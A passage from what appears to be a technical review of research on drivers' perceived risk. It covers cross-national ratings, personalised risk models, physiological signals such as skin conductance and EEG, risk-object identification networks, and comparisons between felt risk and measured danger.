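The ranking of the photographs differed much less. Average ratings from the United States correlated at 0.82 with those from Russia and Ukraine combined. To estimate the correlation expected if nationality had no effect, de Winter and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of the same sizes from their participants. The average correlation between the random groups was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Nationality therefore had at most a small effect on the ranking. Yang and colleagues did not compare their trait groups with random groups in this way.

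Russian and Ukrainian participants gave lower ratings than Americans to most photographs but similar ratings to the riskiest ones. Adding a constant to a model's score for each country would therefore not fully remove the difference, and it would make scores for the most serious scenes too high or too low.

Familiarity with the roads may also matter. Lorenz and colleagues describe a dashcam study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues in which people assessed risk better in scenes from their own culture. If familiarity does matter, a carmaker would need local raters to watch footage of local roads, and where a driver learned to drive might matter more than nationality.

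### Fitting a formula to each driver

Chen and colleagues fitted four numbers to each of their eight simulator drivers, and the results show how differently people can judge the same obstacle. For a cyclist one metre to the side, PODAR's distance discount leaves 37 per cent of the imagined damage for a driver with *B* = 1, but only 2 per cent for a driver with *B* = 4. One of the eight drivers resembled the *B* = 4 case and steered as if obstacles more than a metre away hardly mattered, while two others kept well clear of obstacles.

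Drivers' spoken answers varied more than their steering. When Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to steering, the widest gap between two drivers' discount curves was about 20 percentage points for time and 50 for distance. When they fitted it to spoken answers, the gaps were nearly 60 and 70 points. Drivers' feelings may vary more than their actions, but some of the extra variation may arise because the steering data average four encounters with each obstacle, whereas the spoken data contain only one answer for each.

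The same drivers tend to appear cautious in both sets of fits. Drivers with steep discounts in their steering usually had steep discounts in their spoken answers, with one clear exception for time and another for distance. This consistency is better evidence of real personal differences than the formula's close fit to each driver's data. But both measurements come from the same experiment, so they can't show whether a driver's parameters would be the same a month later.

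The spoken answers also can't show whether one driver feels more risk overall than another. Participants chose their own scales, so Chen and colleagues rescaled each person's answers separately. A warning system would need a common scale or a separate threshold for each driver.

Comparing the personal formulas with one set of parameters shared by all eight drivers would show how much the personal fitting improved the predictions. The method is also demanding, since each driver completed 308 runs.

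### Learning from a driver's own ratings

A model trained on someone's own ratings doesn't need a theory about which traits matter. In *Personalized Safety-focused Control by Minimizing Subjective Risk*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2019) had ten people rate the risk in 857 videos of lane changes on Japanese expressways, from 1 to 5. The researchers then worked out which measurements best predicted each person's ratings.

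The researchers used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. A tree might first split the data by whether the gap ahead is shorter than 20 metres, then by whether the car is going faster than 90 km/h. A measurement is important if splitting the data on it separates risky lane changes from safe ones well.

All ten participants' ratings depended mainly on vehicles in the areas ahead. The researchers note that this may be because the videos showed only the front view. Among the measurements of the car's own motion, speed had a strong influence. The researchers' "objective risk" was the average of the ten people's ratings, so it measures the group's perceived risk rather than actual danger.

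*Personalized Subjective Driving Risk* (Bao, Carballo and colleagues, 2020) predicts an individual's risk rating just before a lane change, when a warning could still help. A random forest identified the factors that mattered to each person, and a bidirectional LSTM then predicted that person's risk level. The paper reports that using individual factors improved the predictions.

Rankings of feature importance can differ between people by chance. For example, if speed and acceleration rise together, a random forest may rely on speed for one participant and acceleration for another, even though both reacted to the same thing. Researchers could check for this by splitting each person's ratings in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves.

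A personal model can only work if one person's repeated ratings of the same scene agree more closely than ratings from two different people. A correlation of 0.6 would leave a lot for a personal model to learn.

Each of the 857 videos covered the three seconds before and after a lane change, for a total of about 86 minutes of footage per person. The personal models in the Berlin study trained on only three and a half minutes. Their error of 19.6 was no lower than the shared model's 19.4, but they were tested on new clips, whereas the shared model had already trained on other people's ratings of its test clips.

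Even a few minutes of a person's ratings can help calibrate predictions for that person. In the Berlin study, predicting a person's ratings from the average of other people's ratings gave an error of 25.1. Using the average of the person's own ratings on the other clips reduced the error to 21.1. Most of the personal model's benefit therefore came from knowing how high that person's ratings usually were.

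A system could also start with a shared model and gradually adapt it to each driver. Bao's doctoral thesis, *Data-driven Personalized Vehicle Control by Modeling Subjective Driving Risk*, describes a controller that keeps updating its settings from a person's driving and feedback about risk. Bao tested it with 30 drivers in simulated lane changes and measured how well it reproduced their driving and whether they associated its manoeuvres with lower risk. For a warning system, researchers would also have to measure how many ratings a driver must give before the adapted model predicts their response to new traffic better than the shared model does.

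## Simulator, test-track and physiological studies

Most of the ratings so far came from people sitting still in front of a screen. A warning system would run in a moving car, where people may judge danger differently.

### What a video leaves out

People watching a video can't feel the car move, control it or be hurt in a crash. The motion they miss can be strong. Braking at 8 metres per second squared pushes a driver against the seat belt with a force equal to about 80 per cent of their body weight. Having no control may also lower viewers' perceived risk, if Fuller is right that risk feels much like task difficulty, because they have no driving task.

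A simulator on a moving platform reproduces some of the motion of driving. A test track adds real obstacles such as kerbs, and a public road adds other traffic. Each step makes the danger more realistic but gives researchers less control over what participants encounter. On a public road, for example, no two participants meet the same lorry in the same place. Participants who may have to steer also can't give their full attention to rating risk.

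### Eight drivers on a test track

*A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) used a real car, a Nissan Leaf, to make the feeling of risk realistic. Eight professional test drivers, all men, drove five laps of a test track. On another day, the car drove itself for 12 laps while they sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The track had bends, two right-angled junctions and a van parked just outside the lane, but no moving traffic.

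Nissan's safety committee ruled out a handheld or foot-operated rating device because the drivers had to be free to take control, so the drivers commented aloud instead. The researchers divided the track into 12 sectors and marked a sector as risky if the driver took over there or made a remark such as "scary". Silence without a takeover counted as no risk. For each pass through a sector, they also calculated the highest Driver's Risk Field score for the car's actual path.

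The researchers then grouped the passes by score and calculated the share of each group that drivers had found risky. On bends, this share rose from zero at the lowest scores to nearly 100% at the highest, and an S-shaped curve fitted the shares with an *r*² of 0.98. For the parked van, the *r*² was 0.59.

The 0.98 measures how well a curve with four adjustable parameters fits 14 averages, not how often the score is right about a single bend. If drivers object to half the bends with a certain score, the curve can fit that average exactly, but a system that alerts at that score will still be wrong half the time.

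The formula gave the sharpest bend a low score because the car slowed so much for it, but gave a much gentler bend a high score because the car passed close to the kerb. A simpler rule would have missed this. Several of the drivers' complaints were also about the kerb.

The model did badly at the junctions. Five of the eight drivers remarked on risk or took over there, though the score never went above 1,000. Kolekar and colleagues call the junction results inconclusive because no high scores occurred, but they also suspect that the model's known weakness at junctions played a part. A warning threshold based on the bend results would probably have missed these complaints.

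The researchers set the formula's parameters using one test driver's laps and applied them to all eight participants, so the results don't depend on fitting the formula to each person. But professional test drivers who are certified to operate an automated car may worry about different things than the car's future owners do.

The experiment also provides little information about timing, because drivers usually commented on a feature after passing it and the researchers could link each remark only to a sector. When the participants drove the car themselves, they slowed down earlier than the model predicted. Kolekar and colleagues attribute this to the model's three-second look-ahead, which they could lengthen.

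### Rating risk in real traffic

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on public roads around Delft and Rotterdam, manually on some stretches and with adaptive cruise control and steering support on others. The drivers reported risk by squeezing a small sensor attached to the right thumb.

A similar sensor had been usable in a simulator, but many drivers struggled with it on the road. Fifteen said they sometimes forgot to press it, fifteen said they sometimes pressed it late, and only eight reported no difficulty. Stapel and colleagues suggest that drivers put safe driving first, or that they don't normally think about risk while driving. If the second explanation is right, asking drivers to rate risk continuously may partly create the feeling of risk that the ratings are meant to measure.

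Drivers rarely reported risk, even in situations researchers would call risky. They did so in 6.5 per cent of cases of strong braking, 5.3 per cent of those with a TTC below three seconds, and 3.2 per cent of those with a time headway below 0.8 seconds. By contrast, the online viewers recruited by He and colleagues gave close following some of their highest ratings. Drivers forgetting to press the button may explain part of the difference, but drivers also choose many of these gaps themselves. A model trained on viewers' ratings could therefore warn drivers about gaps they don't mind. Whether such warnings would be a nuisance or a benefit depends on how dangerous the gaps are.

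### Skin conductance, pupils and heart rate

Physiological signals could avoid forgotten presses. Arousal makes people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better, and nobody can consciously control this. Stapel and colleagues measured skin conductance on the left foot, along with heart rate and pupil size.

Averaged over all cases of strong braking, reported risk peaked 2.35 seconds before the car was braking hardest, and skin conductance peaked 1.25 seconds before. Heart rate rose only afterwards. Skin conductance therefore seems to respond to noticing the danger and not to the effort of braking. Its peak came about a second after the thumb press, and the true delay may be longer because many participants pressed late.

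Averages make skin response look more reliable than it is. At least a quarter of events produced no skin response. When drivers reported risk, the median response was 0.29 microsiemens, about the 75th percentile for periods when nothing happened. An alert set at that level would go off in roughly half of the risky moments and a quarter of the calm ones. If 20 of every 1,000 moments were risky, it would give about 10 correct alerts and 245 false ones.

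A neural network given ten seconds of all three signals did little better. It labelled 58.6 per cent of events as risky and 63.7 per cent of non-events as safe, compared with an average of 50 per cent for guessing. The labels may partly explain this weak result, because the events included strong braking and short TTCs that drivers mostly hadn't reported as risky. Stapel and colleagues still think the most likely explanation is that the signals aren't specific to perceived risk, and they conclude that physiology is not reliable enough for real-time monitoring on the road.

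Simulator studies give somewhat better results for pupil size, but not for heart rate. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues) found that pupil size correlated with perceived risk in the most critical events. Heart rate rose during events, but not in proportion to how critical they were. Beggiato and colleagues found that it fell in uncomfortable situations. In *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians* (Petit, Charron and Mars, 2021), 20 volunteers rode through a simulated crowd, and their reported risk rose more clearly than their physiological responses did.

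### A pedestrian at the stop sign

One simulator experiment nearly separated the effects of felt motion from those of imagined consequences. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people on a moving platform as passengers of a simulated automated car. The car went round a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. A pedestrian crossed in front of it in half of the runs. Participants rated their comfort by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

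Hard braking is unpleasant even on an empty road, so discomfort is not quite the same as perceived risk. But apart from a longer stop, the car moved the same way with and without the pedestrian, so any extra discomfort before it stopped must have come from something other than the motion. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style. This fits Näätänen and Summala's definition of perceived risk.

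Before the last four runs, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant then found a run more aggressive than an identical earlier one. Belief about the consequences can apparently change how a drive feels, which is a problem for video studies because viewers know they are safe.

Van Elburg and colleagues also ran emotion-recognition software on the participants' faces during the most uncomfortable condition. Of the 24 people whose recordings they could analyse, 15 looked neutral throughout. Eight of the other nine looked happy at some point, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was the least detected emotion, with 0.19 per cent of the software's total confidence score. The smiles may have been relief and, if so, a system that interpreted them as contentment would misjudge how the participants had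 felt.

The software may have missed some reactions, because it is relatively poor at recognising fear, the camera sat above the screen, and some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses. But the researchers also watched the footage and found no obvious reactions that the software had missed. Reactions also faded with repetition, and only one person reacted as strongly the second time. People might show more fear in a real car, where they could get hurt.

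### Predicting comfort from motion and skin conductance

The same team trained a neural network to estimate the comfort rating from five seconds of data. The table shows its average error on the ten-point scale.

| Inputs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Car's accelerations | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Skin conductance | 1.23 | 1.66 |
| Accelerations and skin conductance | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Accelerations, skin conductance and TTC | 1.03 | 1.43 |

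Adding skin conductance to the accelerations did not reduce the test error, but it raised the share of predictions within a set margin of the true rating from 62.9 to 65.1 per cent. Adding TTC, which the researchers defined only while the pedestrian was visible, increased the test error. Apart from TTC, the motion data barely differed between runs with and without a pedestrian, so a network using accelerations alone could not learn that the pedestrian doubled the discomfort.

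Van Elburg and colleagues also tested the network on each of the 14 participants after training it on the other 13. Predictions from skin conductance alone correlated positively with every participant's ratings, and significantly for 11 of the 14. Predictions from accelerations correlated much more strongly, and significantly for all 14, and adding skin conductance changed little. The paper reports how many correlations were significant but not how large they were.

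The network was tested on new people, but everyone experienced the same two drives, so it only had to learn how comfort usually rose and fell during each one. The result shows that people tend to feel uncomfortable at the same points. Testing it on a drive with a different bend and stop would show whether it had learned anything more general.

The team is more optimistic about skin conductance than Stapel and colleagues are. A classifier distinguished the calm style from the dynamic one 74 per cent of the time, using the time and size of the largest skin response in each run. But the simulator repeated one short event, and the passengers only had to turn a knob. On the road, steering, conversation and changing traffic can cause similar responses.

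### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp and responds much faster than skin conductance does. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recruited 15 people and obtained usable data from 11. Over four days, each participant sat in a driving simulator wearing a 64-electrode cap and watched 16 videos of about 15 minutes each. The videos showed each person about 400 events, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian staying on the pavement.

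A neural network used EEG for two tasks. In "risk prediction", it used the signal from 2 to 0.5 seconds before an event to tell whether the car was approaching another road user or driving on a clear road. In "danger identification", it used the signal from 0.2 seconds before the event to one second after it to tell whether a hazard had developed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the network's recall for the two classes, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

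| Task | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction | Same people | 95.3% |
| Danger identification | Same people | 85.0% |
| Danger identification | Same people, another day | 77.0% |
| Danger identification | New people | 64.9% |

The 95.3 per cent accuracy does not show that passengers' brains can foresee accidents, because the task counts a pedestrian who stays on the pavement as "risky", just like one who runs into the road. The network may only be detecting that the passenger is looking at nearby traffic, and the car's cameras can detect that traffic directly. The researchers did not report this task's accuracy for new people.

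Danger identification is closer to what a warning system needs. About 0.3 seconds after a car cut in, the averaged EEG recordings showed a P300, a rise in voltage that typically follows an unexpected event. Surprising but harmless events can also cause a P300, so the network may be detecting surprise rather than danger. The labels came from the events' script rather than participants' ratings, so we can't tell from this study how closely EEG follows perceived risk. Participants also only watched video.

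Identifying danger requires a full second of EEG after the event begins, although the network itself takes about 11 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that second. The team suggests that the signal could still help when an automated car's software fails to recognise a hazard.

### Labels and live inputs

| Signal | Delay | What it requires | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
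| Spoken remarks | Often after the event | Talking during the drive | Matched the risk field on bends, on average |
| Thumb sensor or knob | Short, if people remember | A hand on the device | Many drivers forgot or pressed late on the road |
| Skin conductance | Usually 1 to 5 seconds | Electrodes on fingers or foot | Clear in fewer than half of events on the road |
| Pupil size | Close to reported risk | Eye tracker | Also changes with light and workload |
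| Heart rate | After the hardest braking | Chest electrodes | Rises in some studies and falls in others |
| Facial expression | Often after the danger | Camera | No reaction in 15 of 24 people |
| EEG | At least 1 second, for identifying danger | Wet electrode cap | 65% balanced accuracy for new people |

None of the physiological signals could replace ratings as training labels. Skin conductance also rises with workload and motion sickness, so researchers would still have to ask participants what caused the response. It could be useful for checking the ratings, for example by finding stretches where skin conductance rose but the participant didn't turn the rating knob.

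A signal from the driver is useful as a live input only if it improves on what the car already measures. In the simulator, skin conductance barely did so, and measuring it would require the driver to stay in contact with electrodes. An EEG cap is even less practical. A camera needs no contact, but drivers' faces showed little about perceived risk, and pupil size depends so much on light that Stapel and colleagues left tunnels out of their pupil analysis. Body posture may be more promising. On the test track, drivers sometimes held their hands near the steering wheel, presumably when they felt at risk, and a camera could detect that.

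A car can also record when the driver overrides it, without extra sensors. Most takeovers on the test track were accompanied by a remark that the situation felt risky, but ordinary corrections are a much poorer label for perceived risk. On Dutch roads, drivers' steering conflicted with the steering support about three times a minute, and drivers reported risk in only 2.9 per cent of those cases.

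## Learning risk from how drivers brake and steer

Drivers often forget to press a rating button on the road, but a car can still record how they brake and steer. A driver who stops in the middle of a street has probably seen something. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020) therefore defines an object as risky if it influences the driver's behaviour, and calls the task of finding that object risk-object identification. The task needs no ratings, and its result is a particular road user instead of a score.

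### From a stop to its cause

*Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026) introduces RAID, a dataset built for this task from driving in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has 4,691 clips of about seven seconds, each containing one situation that made the driver stop or change course. The ten types of situation include crossing pedestrians, cars cutting in, congestion, traffic lights and stop signs.

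Two experienced drivers watched the clips, imagined themselves at the wheel and drew a box around whatever had most influenced the car. They also labeled when the car carried on undisturbed ("continue"), when it stopped or deviated ("alter"), and whether the driver intended to turn left, turn right or go straight. The labels still depend on human judgment, but of what the car reacted to rather than how dangerous the scene felt. Nobody asked the original drivers for their reasons, so each box is an informed guess.

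The network never sees the boxes during training. It learns only from the "continue" and "alter" labels and, in the fuller version, the intended manoeuvre. It then works as follows:

1. Detect and track the road users, traffic lights and stop signs in three successive camera frames.
2. Describe each object by a list of numbers computed from its part of the image, and the ego vehicle by a list computed from the whole frame.
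3. Link the objects in a graph. An attention calculation like the one in Yang and colleagues' network sets the strength of each link, which is zero if either object is out of view.
4. Pass information along the links, add a prediction of the driver's manoeuvre, and output a confidence for "continue" and for "alter".
5. Mask one object in the images and run the network again. Repeat this for every object.
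6. Name the object whose removal gives the highest confidence in "continue".

Suppose a car has stopped for a pedestrian while a van waits in the next lane. With both in view, the network's confidence in "continue" is 0.10. Removing the van raises it to 0.15, while removing the pedestrian raises it to 0.80, so the network identifies the pedestrian as the risk.

Unlike most rating-based networks, these systems start from camera frames, so their accuracy figures include the detector's and tracker's mistakes.

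### How often the network names the right object

Agarwal and colleagues score the network by comparing the box around the object it identifies with the annotators' box. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An answer counts as correct if the overlap exceeds a threshold, and the final score averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. If the network identifies the right pedestrian but the overlap is 0.82, the answer passes seven of the ten thresholds and scores 70 per cent.

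The table shows the scores on the eight situations with enough clips to test.

| Situation | Random choice (%) | Network without manoeuvre (%) | Network with manoeuvre (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 7.42 | 27.35 | 54.58 |
| Car cutting in | 10.26 | 27.69 | 38.58 |
| Crossing vehicle | 9.56 | 31.05 | 36.13 |
| Jaywalker | 4.40 | 3.42 | 16.06 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 5.90 | 15.64 | 13.89 |
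| Car blocking the lane | 7.38 | 34.48 | 11.67 |
| Stop sign | 5.67 | 11.76 | 4.93 |
| Traffic light | 2.94 | 2.83 | 0.92 |
| Average | 6.99 | 19.28 | 22.10 |

The paper's reported gain of 20.6 per cent is relative. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 18.33 per cent, so the improvement is less than four percentage points. The paper also reports a 23.1 per cent gain on an older Honda dataset, where the network without the manoeuvre scored 40.41 per cent and the best earlier method scored 32.83 per cent.

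Adding the manoeuvre helped most in congestion but made the network much worse at identifying a car blocking the lane. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the labels caused this decline. A driver who swerves around a parked lorry is labelled as going straight, although the video looks like the start of a turn.

### DROID, the earlier version

Li, Chan and Chen (2021) introduced DROID, the method that scored 32.83 per cent. It also removes one road user at a time, but predicts "stop" or "go" from nearly seven seconds of video. They tested it on 630 frames in which the driver had reacted to a crossing vehicle, a crossing pedestrian, a parked vehicle or congestion.

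They also tested whether the removal step was necessary, since the network's attention weights already indicate which object might matter. For crossing vehicles, choosing the object with the largest weight scored 25.0 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for removal. For parked vehicles, the scores were 18.7 and 28.4 per cent. In congestion, the two methods scored about the same, probably because the car directly ahead is an easy choice.

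DROID was much better at predicting whether the driver would stop than at finding the reason. It classified 93 per cent of moments correctly, compared with 77 per cent for always answering "go". But it predicts only a third of a second beyond the last frame it receives, so if the car is already stopped, the network can predict that it will stay stopped. Neither the DROID study nor the RAID study tested how early its network could identify a hazard.

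The earlier 2020 method averaged 47.7 per cent on the same four situations, more than either later network. However, it used a separate network trained for each situation, so a car would have to identify the type of hazard before choosing a network.

### Comparison with a ten-metre rule

In a simulator, researchers can know the true hazard instead of guessing it. For *RiskBench* (2023), Kung, Yang and colleagues had one person drive the ego vehicle while another played the hazard, such as a car turning across its path. They added collisions, obstacles and uneventful drives, for 6,916 scenarios in total. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall:

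F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 2020 removal method reached an F1 of 33.4 per cent, while a rule that named everything within ten metres reached 53.6 per cent. The rule raised more false alarms, however, in 15.2 per cent of uneventful cases against 4.7 per cent for removal. The removal method identified the hazard throughout the last second before the critical moment only 6.9 per cent of the time, so a display based on it would often jump between objects.

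Information about where the car is heading helps considerably. *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (Pao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) converts the camera view into a map seen from above, then adds repulsion from road users and lane lines and attraction towards the car's predicted destination. In simulation, F1 rose from 41.0 to 61.3 per cent, and false alarms about vehicles in the opposite lane fell from 1,951 to 694. On real video, F1 rose only from 50.7 to 56.1 per cent, and precision fell. These figures are upper limits because Pao and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise its F1.

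Training on labelled hazards may still work better than learning from how drivers brake and steer. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained their model, RiskWorld, on labelled hazards and on recordings of how the traffic moved afterwards. Its F1 on RiskBench was 63.0 per cent, with false alarms in 2.1 per cent of uneventful cases. In the collision scenarios, however, its recall was only 40.4 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for the ten-metre rule.

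### Stopping without feeling at risk

A driver who stops at a stop sign on an empty road is obeying the law and may feel no risk, but RAID still labels the sign as the "risk object". The same problem arises in congestion, where the network scores highest, because drivers can queue behind a car without feeling in danger. Even hard braking is a poor sign of felt risk, as the Dutch road study showed.

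Researchers could leave out stops for signs and red lights, as the DROID test did. This would remove the clearest cases of rule-following, but a driver who gives way to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing may also just be following a rule. A small set of ratings could show which kinds of stop people find risky.

A stop can also have several causes. Li and colleagues describe a driver waiting behind another car at a red light. Annotators would name the car, but removing it should not change the driver's behavior, because the light is still red. The same applies to two pedestrians crossing together, since the driver would still wait for one if the other disappeared. In one such scene, DROID gave both pedestrians high risk scores. That is sensible for a warning system, but it suggests that the network was not accurately simulating what the driver would do. Removing objects in pairs would handle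 these cases better, but a scene with 20 objects would require testing 190 pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor results for signs and lights to unreliable detection and to the difficulty of reasoning about objects outside the car's path. The results may also be poor because a junction often has more than one traffic light, so masking one leaves the others visible.

### Hazards the driver missed

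If a driver fails to notice a cyclist and carries on, the behaviour label is "continue". This label correctly records that the driver perceived no risk from the cyclist, but it is harmful for training a safety system because it teaches the network that the cyclist didn't matter. DROID's training method could reinforce this error. It creates more examples by removing a random road user from "go" scenes and keeping the label "go", on the assumption that nobody in the scene was influencing the driver.

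Training on many drivers could compensate for individual oversights. If most drivers brake for a cyclist in a given position, the network may predict "stop" even when one driver doesn't react, and the car could then warn that driver. This approach would fail for hazards that most drivers miss. The tests of DROID and RAID use only situations in which the driver reacted. To find out whether the approach works, researchers would need recordings of near misses in which the driver noticed the hazard too late.

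A road user can also deserve attention before it affects anyone's driving. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) showed 409 simulated clips to 188 people with US driving licences. They asked which vehicles and pedestrians the viewers would watch out for if they took over driving at the end of the clip. The researchers then removed each vehicle and measured how much an automated driving model changed its planned path.

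Gupta and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is 1 if every important object ranks above every unimportant one. Removal alone scored 0.466, while ranking objects by distance scored 0.630. A car in the next lane may have no effect on the current path, but a driver still needs to know it is there. They therefore also tested whether a collision would follow if a vehicle suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes, or if the ego vehicle did. Combining these tests with removal, and ranking pedestrians by distance, raised the score to 0.710.

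### Whether the pedestrian is looking

A pedestrian who has seen the car is less likely to step in front of it. In 695 of the RAID scenarios, annotators marked whether pedestrians were looking towards the car. A network given cropped images of faces detected which pedestrians were looking with an average precision of 0.84, compared with 0.62 when given images of whole bodies.

These figures leave out pedestrians whose gaze the annotators could not judge, and the network was given faces that people had already located. When it had to find the faces itself, average precision fell to 0.53. It was 0.70 for pedestrians looking at the car but only 0.36 for those looking away, whom a driver most needs to know about. Faces turned away are harder to detect, especially when they are small.

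Agarwal and colleagues combine attention with the score from the removal step:

joint risk = (removal score + 1 − looking score) / 2

Suppose a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has a removal score of 0.8. If their looking score is 0.9, the joint risk is 0.45, and if it is 0.1, the joint risk is 0.85. But someone walking along the pavement with their back to the car might have a removal score of 0.1 and a looking score of 0, giving a joint risk of 0.55, which is higher than that of the attentive pedestrian in the road. Multiplying the removal score by a factor for attention would avoid this, because a pedestrian who doesn't affect the car would keep a low score wherever they looked.

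The researchers acknowledge that the two parts may not deserve equal weight and that a driver can look towards a car without noticing it. They illustrate the formula with two example scenes but do not test whether it better predicts drivers' reactions or perceived risk.

### What a named object adds to a warning

A box around a cyclist on the right shows the driver where to look, which a risk score of 3 out of 4 can't do. Identifying the object could also prevent unnecessary alerts. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) proposes using a driver's gaze to estimate which objects they are aware of, so that the car warns only about the others. This wouldn't work with a single score for the whole scene, because the score can't be matched to what the driver has looked at.

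Drivers can remain unaware of an object even when it is highlighted. In a simulator study, *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022), drivers' average awareness score was 0.60 for highlighted objects and 0.52 for those that weren't, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14).

Naming the wrong object can be worse than naming none, because it may draw the driver's eyes away from the real hazard. Kung and colleagues measured a similar effect in an automated car by hiding every object except those a method had picked. In scenarios with another moving road user, the car collided 0.4 per cent of the time when only the true hazard was left visible, and 9.7 per cent of the time when only the 2020 method's choices were.

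Computing time also matters. DROID needs about 0.15 seconds per object, so checking ten objects takes about 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. In tests by Pao and colleagues, working from the overhead map cut computing time by 88 per cent.

Newer driving models can name a hazard in words, such as a pedestrian they are slowing for. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of the written reasons in four such models. This altered the planned path much less than blanking the cameras did, so the stated reason may have little to do with what the car does. The removal method links the named hazard more closely to the network's prediction, because it names an object only after measuring its effect on that prediction, though the driver may still have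 braked for something else.

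## Where perceived risk and measured danger disagree

A model trained on people's risk ratings or braking can learn about a hazard only if people react to it. How serious this weakness is depends on how often perceived risk differs from measured danger, and in which direction.

### The four cases

Perceived risk and measured danger can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. The last column shows what a system that acts on perceived risk alone would do.

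| Perceived risk | Measured danger | Example | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A car forces its way from a slip road into a small gap | Alerts the driver or slows down, correctly |
| High | Low | A car takes a sharp bend slowly, beside a crash barrier | Alerts the driver for nothing, or slows more than safety requires |
| Low | High | A car does 100 km/h on a straight rural road with power poles close to the lane | Gives no alert and keeps its speed |
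| Low | Low | A car leads a line of traffic at constant speed on an open motorway | Gives no alert and keeps its speed, correctly |

The second case causes some annoyance, although passengers in an automated car may prefer to take the bend more slowly. The third case is the hard one because the driver feels no need to slow down, and a model trained on ratings from people who feel the same way gives the system no basis for intervening.

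Measured danger is an estimate too, and whether a scene counts as dangerous can depend on which measure researchers choose. For example, tailgating at a steady speed is safe by time to collision (TTC) but dangerous by time headway.

### Merging traffic in the RISEE dataset

In *RISEE dataset*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected risk ratings and danger measures for the same traffic. They filmed a motorway slip road from a drone, picked out scenarios in which vehicles interacted closely, and rebuilt them in simulation software as videos from the driver's seat. Volunteers sat in a driving simulator, watched each video twice and rated its risk from 1 to 5. The final dataset has 3,567 ratings of 179 scenarios from 101 people, about 20 per scenario.

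The researchers measured danger in each scenario by the lowest TTC to any vehicle ahead or behind, and by the highest value of an index called DNDA. DNDA is based on the area the car can still drive into and approaches 1 as a situation becomes critical.

The average ratings correlated with both measures (*p* < 0.001), but Wu and colleagues describe the agreement as limited. With 179 scenarios, a correlation of about 0.25 would be enough to reach that *p*-value, so it is a poor guide to how strong the agreement is. TTC also can't be used to rank the calmer scenarios, because the researchers counted every value above five seconds as five.

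Most scenarios scored low to moderate on the danger measures but moderate on perceived risk. Wu and colleagues think the volunteers also responded to things the measures leave out, such as a nearby guardrail or a car crossing lane markings. This explanation is plausible, but the higher perceived-risk scores are weak evidence that people overestimate danger. Before rating anything, the volunteers watched a typical safe scenario and a typical critical one to set the ends of their scale. A 3 therefore means roughly halfway between those two videos, and there is no reason to expect it to match the middle of the DNDA scale.

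In one scenario, the car forces its way onto the motorway, nearly hits a vehicle in the main lane, then tries to overtake another in the acceleration lane and nearly hits that one too. The lowest time to collision (TTC) was 0.57 seconds, and everyone gave the highest risk rating. In another, the car joins the motorway and crosses straight to the far lane with plenty of room around it. The lowest TTC was 3.74 seconds, but the ratings ranged widely. Some viewers apparently saw an easy manoeuvre, while others objected to the consecutive lane changes, which are illegal in China, and to how close the car came to the guardrail.

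Breaking a traffic rule with nobody nearby may feel risky without making a collision more likely. But the guardrail is a real hazard, and a TTC calculated only for other vehicles ignores it. TTC may therefore understate the danger in that scenario, and the high ratings may be partly right.

More than three quarters of the volunteers were aged 19 to 25, and over half either had no licence or drove less than once a month. RISEE can show where their perceptions of risk differ from TTC, but the perceptions of a more experienced group might differ from TTC in other scenarios.

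### Roads that feel safer than they are

RISEE measures the danger of particular moments in traffic, whereas *What's the Risk?* (Charlton, Starkey and colleagues, 2014) measured the danger of the road itself. The researchers filmed rural New Zealand highways from a car travelling at the speed limit, mostly 100 km/h, with as few other vehicles as possible. Sixty-nine drivers watched 28 minutes of this video in a simulator and turned a thumbwheel to show how unsafe they felt. The researchers compared the average rating at 77 points with the road's score in KiwiRAP, the national road assessment programme. KiwiRAP uses 13 design features, including lane width, bends and roadside hazards, to score each 100 metres of road.

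Across all 77 points, the correlation between perceived risk and the road score was only 0.08. Leaving out the 20 junctions raised it to 0.77. People judged the open road well but rated the risk at junctions moderately low, although the ten highest danger scores were all at junctions.

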